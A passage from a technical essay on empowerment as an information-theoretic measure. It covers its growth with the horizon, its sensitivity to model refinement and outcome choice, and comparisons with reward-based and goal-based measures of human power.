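The continuity theorem therefore does not guarantee that small errors in probability are harmless, because it applies only when the distance is small, and small errors can produce a large distance. Fatmi and colleagues (2026) show that two bisimilar states are safe from such jumps exactly when they can be run side by side in a way that brings both to the very same state with probability 1. A polynomial-time algorithm can check this condition. Their result is for models without actions, but it suggests which states one should hesitate to merge before computing empowerment over long horizons.

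For a fixed horizon, dₙ avoids the problem because each of its finitely many rounds depends continuously on the probabilities. Ending the run at a random time also helps. If a run continues with probability 0.9 before each step and the models differ by 1% per step, matched runs have at most about an 8% chance of diverging before the end.

### Growth with the horizon

Empowerment over the last reading can never exceed log₂ m, however long the agent acts, but empowerment over the whole record has no such limit. Mestel proved that in deterministic systems it grows either linearly or logarithmically. When only the agent acts, this follows from counting the possible records, because empowerment is the logarithm of their number. If the agent can return to some state by two routes that take the same number of steps but give different readings, each return offers a new choice. The number of records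 then grows exponentially, so empowerment grows linearly. If there is no such state, the agent can only decide how long to stay in each loop before leaving it for good. A finite model has finitely many loops, so the number of records grows no faster than a power of n, and empowerment grows at most logarithmically.

The free-choice drinks machine is of the second kind. The customer decides when to pay, when to order and which drink to take, which allows n² + 1 different records in n steps. Over 100 steps, that amounts to only 13.3 bits.

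Mestel regards linear leaks as dangerous and logarithmic leaks as broadly safe, because a logarithmic leak gives an attacker at most a polynomial advantage over guessing a secret. An agent keeps getting new choices under linear growth, but under logarithmic growth it can mostly decide only when to use up a fixed supply of them.

Mestel leaves the growth rate for probabilistic systems as an open problem, but adding a transition with a very small probability can clearly change it. Suppose that, after dispensing a drink, the machine has a one in a thousand chance at each step of returning to "ready". This hardly matters over five steps, but over a million steps a customer who watches the display can order about a thousand drinks and choose coffee or tea each time. That gives about 1,000 bits or more, compared with 40 bits for the original machine.

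## What happens to empowerment when the model is refined?

Refining a world model can raise empowerment, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on which part of the model gains detail. A modeller might split a sensor reading in two, add an action, learn that a floor is slippery, or discover a hidden state. In each case, a map f takes each state of the refined model to a state of the old one.

Rosas proposes that an agent should start learning in a coarse model and move to a finer one as soon as its learning error falls to the size of the error caused by the coarseness. This rule assumes a fixed reward, so extra detail only improves the estimate of a given quantity. With empowerment, extra detail can also change the quantity itself, because it can change which outcomes count as different.

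### Refinements that change nothing

If f merges only bisimilar states, and the old model keeps their readings and combined transition probabilities, the old model is a *bisimulation quotient* of the new one. By the theorem for bisimilar states, every new state s′ has the same empowerment over readings as f(s′), whatever feedback the agent has.

For raw-state empowerment, the modeller also has to carry over the outcome. If the outcome was the old state, it must become f(S′), where S′ is the new model's final state. The two values are then equal by the same theorem, with the old state as the reading. If the modeller uses S′ itself as the outcome, the value may rise for no good reason, as it did with the copied lit states.

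Other refinements change the outcome, the actions, the horizon or the transition probabilities:

| What the refinement does | Effect on empowerment |
|---|---|
| Splits readings | Never lowers it |
| Adds actions | Never lowers it |
| Lengthens the horizon | Can raise or lower it |
| Adds noise to a transition that seemed certain | Usually lowers it, but can raise it |
| Splits a state into hidden contexts | Never lowers the average, but can lower the value of a single state |

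### Finer readings

Suppose the old reading Y can be worked out from the new reading Y′. For any way of choosing the actions A,

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; Y′) ≤ I(A; Y) + log₂ k,

where k is the largest number of new readings that correspond to one old reading. The left-hand part is the *data-processing inequality*: processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The right-hand part follows in the same way as Csaky's limit on raw-state empowerment, since at most k values of Y′ remain possible once we know Y. Both parts hold for every distribution over actions, so they also hold for the maximum.

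Suppose the display on the free-choice drinks machine reads "dispensed" after either drink. A customer who has paid and must press one of the two drink buttons has 0 bits of empowerment. If the display instead names the drink, one reading becomes two and the customer's empowerment rises to 1 bit, the largest gain the inequality allows. Showing the time on the display would also split its readings, but the customer cannot affect the clock, so empowerment would stay the same.

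In the linear-Gaussian method of Shah and colleagues, the sensor is a matrix that selects the parts of the state the agent seeks to control. Adding a row to the matrix refines the sensor's reading, so it cannot lower the capacity.

A better sensor can increase empowerment only up to a limit. Capdepuy proves that empowerment is at most the smaller of the capacity from the actions to the state of the world and the capacity from that state to the sensor. Sharper eyes also don't increase the empowerment of an agent that can only make sounds, because it can't see the effects of its actions.

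The log₂ k upper limit assumes the agent chooses from the same policies as before. If the agent can also react to the finer readings, it may gain more than that.

### The pushable box

The 2005 box experiment of Klyubin and colleagues, in which perceiving a pushable box raised empowerment near it, shows how much finer readings can add. These are the ranges of five-step empowerment, in bits, across starting cells:

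| What the sensor reports | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's position | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 everywhere |
| The positions of the agent and the box | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 to 7.79 |

If the sensor omits the pushable box, empowerment is the same everywhere, as on an open grid, where the agent can reach 61 cells from any position. If the sensor includes the box, empowerment peaks at 7.79 bits, which corresponds to about 221 combinations of final positions for the agent and box. Empowerment rises because the agent can distinguish more of its effects, even though its influence over the world is unchanged.

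The rise of 1.86 bits is consistent with the limit above. Since 221 is more than three times 61, at least one final cell must occur with four or more box positions, so k is at least 4 and the limit is at least 2 bits.

Empowerment drops only slightly near a fixed box. An agent right beside the box can reach 58 cells instead of 61, because it cannot enter the box's cell or get around the box in time to reach the two furthest cells directly behind it.

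### More actions and longer horizons

An extra action can only enlarge the reachable set, so it cannot lower empowerment. If an agent has 𝔈 bits of empowerment over one step, a single new action can raise this to at most log₂(2^𝔈 + 1), which adds at most one to the effective number of outcomes, 2^𝔈. To see why, let w be the probability of using the new action and h(w) the entropy of an event with that probability. Even an observer who was told whether the agent had used the new action would learn at most h(w) + (1 − w)𝔈 bits in total. The maximum of this expression over w is log₂(2^𝔈 + 1).

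Suppose a customer who has paid can choose between coffee and tea, and then discovers a refund lever that returns the display to "ready". Empowerment rises from 1 bit to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, the maximum for three distinct outcomes.

This guarantee requires that the agent can still do everything it could do before. A refined model might replace "push" with "push gently" and "push hard". This meets the requirement if the old action was one of these or a random mixture of them. But if the agent in the refined model cannot push at all when its battery is low, empowerment may fall in those states.

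A longer horizon can lower empowerment even in a deterministic world. For example, an agent at the top of two water slides that end in the same pool has 1 bit of empowerment over one step, because it can choose which slide to be on. Over two steps it has 0 bits, because it ends up in the pool either way, and feedback would not help. In the trap-filled grid, by contrast, open-loop values fell because the agent could not correct its course.

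Empowerment cannot fall in either of these ways if the agent has an action that always leaves the state unchanged. The agent could then carry out any shorter sequence of actions and wait, so the longer horizon would offer every outcome that the shorter one did. The agent on the slide has no such action, and in the trap-filled grid, even staying put was unsafe.

Shorter time steps raise a similar issue. If the modeller replaces one-second steps with steps of a tenth of a second, five steps cover only half a second, and looking equally far ahead takes fifty. Empowerment over those fifty steps cannot be lower than before if the agent can reproduce each old action by repeating a new one ten times.

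### Noise in a transition that seemed certain

Suppose that each of two actions appears to lead to its own reading with certainty, which gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment. Closer study shows that each action produces the other reading one time in ten. Empowerment falls to 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits, the same as for the faulty lamp. If the error occurs one time in four, empowerment falls to 0.19 bits.

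By the data-processing inequality, noise cannot raise empowerment if it scrambles the old outcome in a way that doesn't depend on the action. The new reading is then a corrupted copy of the old one, so it cannot contain more information about the action. Noise also cannot raise empowerment if the agent could already produce every possible reading with certainty, because empowerment was already at its maximum.

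In other cases, discovering noise can raise empowerment. Suppose that in the old model a lamp stays dark whichever of two buttons the agent presses, but one button actually lights it one time in ten. The agent's empowerment is then about 0.055 bits instead of 0, because the two actions, which had the same result in the old model, now differ in their chance of lighting the lamp.

### Hidden contexts

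Apparent noise may turn out to depend on a hidden condition. Suppose a drinks machine with two buttons is out of order half the time, but its display reads "paid" after payment whether or not it works. In a model with a single "paid" state, each press succeeds half the time, so the customer has half a bit of empowerment just after payment. A refined model splits this state into a working one, where both buttons deliver and the customer has 1 bit, and a broken one, where the customer has 0 bits. The average is still half a bit.

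The review *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* calls the value that ignores the context *context-free* empowerment. It is the capacity of the averaged channel, which, as Capdepuy showed, is never more than the average capacity of the separate states. Salge and colleagues place partial information between the two:

𝔈(free) ≤ 𝔈(K) ≤ 𝔈(R).

Here K is any partial information the agent has about the state before it acts, and R is the full state. 𝔈(K) and 𝔈(R) are averages over the possible values of K and R, weighted by their probabilities.

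The left-hand part holds because, for any fixed distribution over actions, a mixture of channels has no more mutual information than the separate channels have on average. The distribution that is best for the averaged probabilities therefore transmits at least as much, on average, when the contexts are known. Choosing the best distribution for each context cannot lower this average. The same argument within each value of K proves the right-hand part.

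In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues write that state-specific empowerment is never smaller than the value calculated for a global distribution over states. This is true of the average over states, but not of every individual state, as the broken machine example shows.

Knowing the context helps the agent choose an action and interpret its result. Capdepuy proves that, if the agent's choice of actions is unchanged, the gain from interpretation is at most the information that the context carries about the state. The total gain can be larger.

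For example, imagine a machine with 32 drink buttons and a hidden switch. In one position, the switch makes the first sixteen buttons work, and in the other it makes the remaining sixteen work. Both positions are equally likely. A customer presses one button after paying:

- If the switch stays hidden, each button delivers its drink half the time, and the customer has ½ × log₂ 32 = 2.5 bits.
- If the display reveals the switch after the press, a failed press also carries some information, and the customer has 3 bits.
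- If the display reveals it before the press, the customer can choose any of sixteen drinks or no drink, and has log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits.

The switch carries only 1 bit, but knowing it in advance adds 1.59 bits. Reacting to finer readings also lets the gain exceed the log₂ k limit here, since splitting "paid" into two readings would otherwise add at most 1 bit.

An agent may be able to work out the context from its own history. Capdepuy tested this on an 8 by 8 grid where the agent could move in four directions and sense only which of the adjacent sides had walls. One-step empowerment was about 0.25 bits without context and 0.69 bits when the agent knew its last action and current sensor reading. That pair had an entropy of 3.86 bits, but a six-state summary that kept about 2 of those bits still gave an empowerment of 0.69 bits, so nearly half of the information in the pair made no difference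 to empowerment.

Klyubin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a Sony AIBO, a robot dog. Every two seconds, the robot tilted its head to a random angle and recorded the distance measured by an infrared sensor. The researchers put a book in front of it for some of the 1,000 actions. They then searched for a two-state memory that raised the robot's empowerment as much as possible, without using any information about the book in the search. Where knowing about the book would have raised empowerment significantly, the search tended to find a memory that raised it almost as much.

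Context-free empowerment ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits across different numbers of bins for the angles and distances, and empowerment with knowledge of the book ranged from 0.61 to 2.15 bits. The choice of bins therefore affected the value much more than knowledge of the book did.

### When refinement reverses a ranking

A refinement affects an agent's behaviour most when it changes which state has the higher empowerment. Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms. In the first, it can turn a lamp red, green or blue, which gives it log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In the second, it can press one of eight piano keys or none. If its sensor registers only sound or silence, the piano room gives 1 bit and the agent chooses the lamp room. If the sensor can distinguish the eight notes, the same piano room has nine outcomes and gives log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, so the agent chooses it instead.

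The data-processing bounds limit such reversals. Splitting each reading into at most k new ones cannot lower the leading state's empowerment, and it can raise the other's by at most log₂ k bits. A state that leads by more than log₂ k bits therefore stays ahead, as long as the agent's policies stay the same. In this example, sound splits into eight notes, so the lamp would have needed a lead of more than 3 bits to be sure of staying ahead, and it led by 0.58 bits.

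A correction to the transition probabilities can have the same effect with no change to the sensor. Cells beside a fixed box have less empowerment than distant cells, but cells beside a pushable box have more if the sensor includes the box. Klyubin and colleagues present these as two worlds, but they could also be one agent's model before and after it first tries to push the box. An agent that ranks next states by empowerment would keep away from the box under the old model and approach it under the new one.

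Refining a model to separate hidden contexts can reverse a ranking in one context and preserve it in another. A single "paid" state that covers both working and broken machines has an empowerment of 0.5 bits, slightly less than the faulty lamp's 0.53. Once the model separates them, a working machine ranks above the lamp and a broken one below it. An agent that can tell them apart and picks the better option each time averages about 0.77 bits.

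### Too much detail

Empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences or the logarithm of the number of possible sensor readings. Salge and colleagues warn that if one of these numbers is much larger than the other, every state may reach the smaller of the two limits. Empowerment is then the same in every state, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one over another.

Their example is an agent that senses every action it has taken. Every state then has the same empowerment, as in the maze whose states contained a log of the agent's moves. Over n steps, it is n log₂ |A| bits, where |A| is the number of actions available at each step. For five steps and five actions, this is again about 11.6 bits, and noise in the transitions would not lower it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* notes that empowerment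 with feedback is also at most n log₂ |A| bits when the outcome is the whole trajectory.

The map can flatten gradually. Compare two cells in a maze, a dead end with one exit and an open cell with four. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and we measure empowerment over one step:

| What the sensor reports | Dead end (bits) | Open cell (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
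| Position | 1 | 2.32 | 1.32 |
| Position and whether the motor ran | 1.58 | 2.32 | 0.74 |
| Position and the last action | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |

The second sensor lets the agent distinguish pushing against a wall from standing still. Its reading therefore also records a little of what the agent did, which raises the dead end's empowerment even though the dead end is just as confined as before.

Such records can enter a model by accident, for example if a robot's readings include its latest motor commands. To prevent this, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) specifies that the output of its empowerment channel does not include a copy of the actions.

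Salge and colleagues call the general phenomenon the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Gods who know everything and can do anything see no structure in the world, so they must act through agents with limited knowledge and power. An empowerment map needs similar limits, and Salge and colleagues leave the right level of detail as an open research question.

### A better description or a better sensor

The same change to a model can describe two different events. Suppose a new model of a drinks machine distinguishes two "paid" states. An engineer may have fitted a better display that shows the difference, which can add to the customer's empowerment by providing new readings. Or a modeller may have learned about two hidden states that the display still doesn't distinguish. Both states should then still have the reading "paid", and the context-free value is still the right one for a customer who sees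 only the display.

*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) points out that agents in standard reinforcement learning cannot change their sensors or available actions, so they can increase their empowerment only by moving to more empowered states. If the calculated empowerment of a single state rises while the sensors, actions, horizon and world stay the same, either the old calculation was inaccurate or somebody has redefined the outcome.

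Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, vary the structure of an agent's world model and obtain agents with different degrees of empowerment. Each agent is in a T-shaped maze, where it can go left, go right or consult a cue. They calculate empowerment as the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to the observations it anticipates, so the values depend on what the agent expects its actions to do.

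A new sensor also need not refine the old one. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues used artificial evolution to design sensors for an agent on a grid with a signal source at its centre. Each sensor had up to 20 detectors, and its reading was which detector received the strongest signal. The search favoured high four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each detector. For agents up to 11 cells from the source, the best detectors formed a cluster that roughly captured the agent's displacement from the source. From 12 cells outward, they formed an arc that captured only the direction of that displacement.

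Which design is better depends on where the agent is, so neither is a finer version of the other. The data-processing inequality guarantees that a new sensor is at least as good as the old one only if the old reading can be recovered from the new one, so it gives no such guarantee when an agent exchanges a cluster for an arc.

### Carrying a value from one model to another

The problem of keeping a value when the model changes also arises for agents with ordinary goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose utility function assigns values to the states of its model. If the agent adopts a new model, the function may no longer apply. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model that may contain no clearly defined atoms.

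De Blanc looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones, and another in the opposite direction. Both may be random. Ideally, each model can simulate the other. Translating a state, taking an action in the other model and translating back should give almost the same result as taking the action directly, and the two models should predict the same readings. De Blanc searches for the maps that minimize the mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

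The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and then learns that there are five. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. The best maps from ten runs match the ends with the ends, and the new middle cell corresponds to each of the two old inner cells with probability about one half. These maps preserve the agent's goal of standing at the right end.

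Empowerment does not carry over in this way. In the table below, the carried values are averages of the old corridor's values under φ, and the recalculated values come from the five-cell model. All are in bits:

| Horizon and method | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, carried over | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One step, recalculated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
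| Two steps, carried over | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1 |
| Two steps, recalculated | 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 1 | 1 |

From the middle of the longer corridor, one step in either direction leads to another inner cell, so the reading doesn't change and the agent has zero empowerment. Neither of the old inner cells had zero empowerment, so averaging their values cannot give zero. Over two steps, the middle is the only cell from which the agent can produce all three readings.

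The agent can recalculate its empowerment because both models have the same actions and readings, as de Blanc assumes throughout. De Blanc observes that defining a utility function entirely on percepts avoids an ontological crisis for the same reason. But de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, and a signal the agent receives is only a proxy for those effects.

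Raw-state empowerment still faces the crisis, because its outcome is a state of the old model, so somebody has to decide which new states count as the same outcome. A random map such as φ would make this outcome noisy, since an agent in the middle cell would be counted as in one old cell or the other by chance. De Blanc leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors are replaced. In that case, somebody must choose a new outcome even for empowerment over readings.

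## Which differences between outcomes should count?

Empowerment counts every difference in the outcome variable and weights them all equally. A switch that turns a hospital ventilator on or off gives its user 1 bit, and so does a switch that changes a status light from green to blue. The formula can treat the two switches differently only through the choice of outcome variable.

We can judge each way of distinguishing outcomes by two tests. Empowerment should stay the same when we describe the same world with a different model, and higher empowerment should mean more control that would help with something the agent might want. Raw states fail the first test, because adding a copy of a state to the model can raise empowerment. The alternatives are sensor readings, classes of bisimilar states, and outcomes weighted by possible rewards or goals.

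### Sensor readings

Klyubin and colleagues counted only differences that show up in the agent's own sensor readings. This choice passes the first test as long as the sensors stay the same, because copies of a state give the same reading.

It does less well on the second. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes observations as a proxy for the states an agent can bring about. This proxy can miss differences that matter and count differences that don't. Someone who silently locks a door changes what can happen next, but the final observation may not show it. A television remote with 500 channels gives its user log₂ 500 ≈ 8.97 bits, while a front door that can be open or shut gives 1 bit, so an agent that seeks empowerment over what it sees will prefer the remote to the door.

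If the readings are continuous, the report of them must also include a resolution or a noise level to set which differences are too small to matter, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) does.

### Classes of bisimilar states

Suppose instead that the outcome is the class of bisimilar states the agent ends up in. This outcome changes as soon as the door is silently locked, because the locked and unlocked states have different futures. It also ignores exact copies. But it passes the first test only when the transition probabilities are exactly right.

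A machine might have two buttons that each put it into a different hidden state. Both states read "ready", and from either one the next press lights a lamp 99% of the time. The states are bisimilar, so the choice of button gives 0 bits of empowerment measured over bisimulation classes. If a new estimate puts the lamp's reliability at 99.1% in one state, the states fall into different classes and this empowerment rises to 1 bit. Measured over the lamp's reading after the next press, empowerment would rise only to about 0.00002 bits.

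Bisimulation doesn't remove trivial differences either. It merges states only if no later reading can separate them, so all 500 television channels still count. The features kept by Bastankhah and colleagues' skill learners have the same limitation. They exclude what the agent cannot affect, but still include trivial things that it can.

A model could also leave such distinctions out from the start. *What Is Worth Representing* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) scores each candidate element of a model by how much it would expand the agent's future capacity to model and plan. In the paper's simulations, building models this way contributed more than exploration did to recovering enough of a world's structure and to transferring knowledge to new tasks. An agent could use such scores to drop the channels. But the scores depend on what the agent can already represent, so two agents in the same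 world might count different outcomes.

### A reward revealed later

An option may be useless to an agent that already knows what it wants. Wilson and colleagues borrow an example from Daniel Polani, in which a footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball almost anywhere but has only one option worth taking. Extra options may still be useful before the agent knows its goal, and how useful they are depends on which goals are likely.

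Ji and colleagues make this precise for models with finitely many states. An agent waits in state s with a set of skills. Somebody draws a random reward r(x) for every state x and reveals all of them, and the agent then picks the skill with the highest expected reward. The rewards are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/b(x), where b is a reference distribution over the states. If b is uniform over m states, every reward has variance m. The agent's expected gain is

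J(s) = E[ max over skills z of Σ p(x | s, z) r(x) ], summing over states x,

where p(x | s, z) is the chance that skill z ends in x, and E averages over the random rewards. If the agent had to choose before seeing the rewards, every skill would earn 0 on average, so J is purely the value of choosing afterwards. The theorem gives a lower bound on it:

J(s) ≥ I(Z; S₊ | s) ÷ (c√(2π)), where c is the maximum of ln(1 + x)/√x, about 0.80.

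The information here is in nats. Each nat guarantees a gain of about 0.50, and each bit about 0.34. For the best set of skills, the information equals the empowerment of s.

The proof has two steps:

1. The best skill earns at least as much as any particular skill and at least as much as one picked at random. The expected value of the larger of two mean-zero quantities is half the expected size of the gap between them. The gap is Gaussian here, so J is at least its standard deviation divided by √(2π).
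2. That standard deviation grows with the difference between one skill's results and the average results. Ji and colleagues show that its root-mean-square over the skills is at least the mutual information divided by c.

With two skills that lead with certainty to two different states, the gain is 0.80 and the guarantee is 0.34. With sixteen such skills, the gain is about 7.1 and the guarantee is only 1.4. The bound is most informative when the agent can reliably produce a few distinct results.

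### Where information and reward part ways

A lower bound doesn't show that the state with more empowerment offers the larger gain. Ji and colleagues compare two states. In the first, each of two skills reaches its own target with certainty. In the second, each of three skills reaches its own target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two targets with probability 7/60. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and a gain of 0.80, while the second has about 0.57 bits and a gain of 0.95, so the less empowered state is the better place to wait.

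This comparison uses a separate reward prior for each state, with a variance of 2 for the first state's targets and 3 for the second's, so some of the second state's advantage comes from larger rewards. If every reward has variance 1, the first state gains slightly more, 0.56 compared with 0.55. But a small change restores the reversal. If each of the three skills hits its own target 80% of the time and each other target 10% of the time, the second state gains 0.59, while its empowerment is still only 0.66 bits. A third option raises the chance that at least one target has a high reward, and occasional misses reduce information more than they reduce reward.

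In continuous worlds, an agent can have high empowerment even though its choices barely affect the reward. Suppose a robot arm always has time to reach and stop at any of 1,024 positions inside a ball with a radius of half a millimetre. It then has 10 bits of empowerment. If the reward is smooth, changing by at most one unit per millimetre, the choice of position cannot change it by more than one unit. Adding positions raises empowerment without limit, and shrinking the ball brings the difference in reward as close to zero as we like. Ji and colleagues prove that both can happen at once, so the theorem for finite models has no counterpart for smooth rewards in continuous ones.

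The theorem also needs a reward prior that treats all states alike. If rewards vary more along some patterns of states than others, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the square root of the smallest variance, which may be zero. For example, a radio with 1,024 stations gives its listener 10 bits of empowerment. If the listener always enjoys every station equally, she gains nothing by choosing one, however much her enjoyment varies from day to day. Ji and colleagues construct such a case for any number of skills and any fixed total variance of the rewards.

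We could therefore replace empowerment with J itself, which measures useful control by definition, provided that the prior is right. J only partly passes the first test. The factor 1/b keeps J the same if a modeller splits each state in two and every skill divides its probability evenly between the halves. Each reward's variance doubles, so the distribution of returns doesn't change. With a fixed variance of 1, the variance of the returns would halve. But the prior gives each copy of a state its own reward, so if the agent can choose between two copies, J rises from 0 to 0.80. To prevent this, the modeller has to attach rewards to readings, or give bisimilar states the same reward.

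### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Their alternative starts from a set of goals a person might have, each represented by the states in which it counts as attained. For each goal g, the capability C(g) is the probability that the person would reach it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The person's *individual power* is

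power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summing over all the goals.

Heitzig and Potham derive the form of this sum from axioms. For instance, adding an unreachable goal must not change a person's power, and the powers from two unconnected situations must add up. Under another axiom, reliable control must count for more, so a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. This requires ζ to be above 1, and they suggest 2. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power.

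If the goals are "bright" and "dark", the lamp that obeys its switch nine times in ten gives a power of 0.85 bits at ζ = 1 and 0.70 bits at ζ = 2, compared with an empowerment of 0.53 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that when a fully rational person makes a single choice and each outcome is a goal, power at ζ = 1 is at least as large as empowerment. This can fail for people who make mistakes, because capability depends on how a person actually behaves. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible, whereas one that maximised individual power would stop at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19.

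Individual power can also change with the model. Take the display that any button changes permanently to "lit", and let each lit state in the model be a separate goal. Leaving out discounting and the present state, the values are:

| How the model represents "lit" | Gain J | Power, ζ = 1 (bits) | Power, ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two copies, and each of two buttons leads to its own | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
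| Two copies, and a fair coin picks one | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With ζ = 2, even copies that nobody controls change the result, because two goals that each succeed half the time together count for less than one that always succeeds. The problem disappears if the goal is "the display reads lit", which covers both copies. When Heitzig and Potham derived the formula for capability, they considered axioms about model refinement but left them out because of the extra notation. They then chose the simplest formula that met the remaining axioms. They list the model's level of detail and the choice of goals among the things that could go wrong in a real system.

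### What an outcome reveals about a goal

In November 2026, Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jobst Heitzig connected individual power to empowerment in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They consider a person who holds one of N goals and a robot that doesn't know which. An observer who initially considers every goal equally likely watches the sequence of states. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the goal and that sequence, or how much the observer learns about the goal. They use the closed-loop version of empowerment, with the whole sequence of states as the outcome.

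If no sequence can satisfy two goals, the three measures form a chain:

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from the person's actions ≤ empowerment.

B is a lower bound calculated from individual power. With e = 1 − 2^power/N, it equals log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), or 0 if e is larger than (N − 1)/N, the error rate of random guessing. To prove the first inequality, suppose the observer guesses whichever goal the sequence satisfied. The guess is wrong with probability at most e, so Fano's inequality limits the remaining uncertainty about the goal. The second inequality holds because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The third holds because empowerment is a maximum over policies, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

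None of the inequalities works in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with four rooms, each of which is a goal, and a board of seven on-off switches that nobody cares about. The robot can make either the doors or the board respond to the person, who has three steps:

| What responds | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Chance of attaining any chosen goal |
|---|---|---|---|
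| The board | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The doors | 3.70 | 2 | 1 |

A robot that maximises empowerment picks the board. The doors' 3.70 bits include some for the time of entry, but the robot would make the same choice if only the final state counted. The board would then give 6 bits, from 64 reachable patterns, and the doors would give log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

High goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose an interface delivers either of two goals 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits and the floor is 0.53. If somebody swaps the two results, an observer learns just as much, but a person who keeps pressing the same buttons never gets what they want. Someone who noticed the swap could press the other button and succeed 90% of the time again. Empowerment is the same after the swap, which is correct only if the person can learn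 to switch buttons.

The researchers also simulated 1,000 random worlds without useless controls or swapped results. Each world had 50 states, and in each state eight actions led to five outcomes, all goals. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of the worlds, which the researchers compare to a coin flip. Two random picks from 50 states would agree 2% of the time, so 57.8% is substantial agreement, though too little for one measure to replace the other.

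For goals that can overlap, a second lower bound on goal revelation uses only two averages: how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and how many goals a typical sequence satisfies, intended or not. Interaction logs can supply both if they record the goal the person was pursuing. If people succeed 90% of the time and a typical sequence satisfies two of eight goals, goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend this bound for monitoring a deployed system but not for training it, because a system rewarded on its own measurement would corrupt the measurement.

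### Does counting everything avoid a judgement?

The usual defence of counting every distinction is that nobody has to decide in advance what matters. Any list of goals may leave out the one that turns out to be important. In the example of the rooms and the board, if the person had wanted to make a pattern on the board, the robot that froze the board and opened the doors would have made that impossible.

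But giving outcomes equal weight is also a judgement, and it depends on how finely someone has divided them. The television counts for more than the front door because it has 500 channels, and a different sensor would change the weights without changing what the viewer wants. The reward theorem also depends on such a division, since its "neutral" prior is neutral only between the states in a particular model.

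In larger worlds, the choice of which variables count as the outcome can change what an agent learns to do. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, train one policy to learn skills and a second to seek states where those skills have distinguishable results. They put a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball. When all 42 of the world's variables counted, the robot walked to the middle of the arena, and it could be empowered without touching the ball. When only the ball's position counted, the robot walked to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. In one version of the method that used all 42 variables, the skills differed only by small perturbations, which gave high information without meaningful behaviour.

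In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the researchers counted only differences in the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because precise control over those would include skills that make the agent less healthy. The agent unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements without any external reward, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method driven by intrinsic motivation. This shows that seeking empowerment can produce useful behaviour in a complex world, but only after people had decided which part of it should count.

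A broad set of goals is a compromise between counting every difference and guessing what one person wants. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the set from general data about human goals, of the kind language models have already learned from, without predicting any individual's aims. Empowerment is still useful alongside such a set, because the chain of inequalities holds for every set of mutually exclusive goals. Low empowerment therefore limits how reliably a person can attain the goals in any such set, though high empowerment doesn't guarantee that they can attain those in a particular one. For example, a person with 1 bit of empowerment can have at most about a 63% chance of attaining a chosen goal, averaged over any eight mutually exclusive goals.
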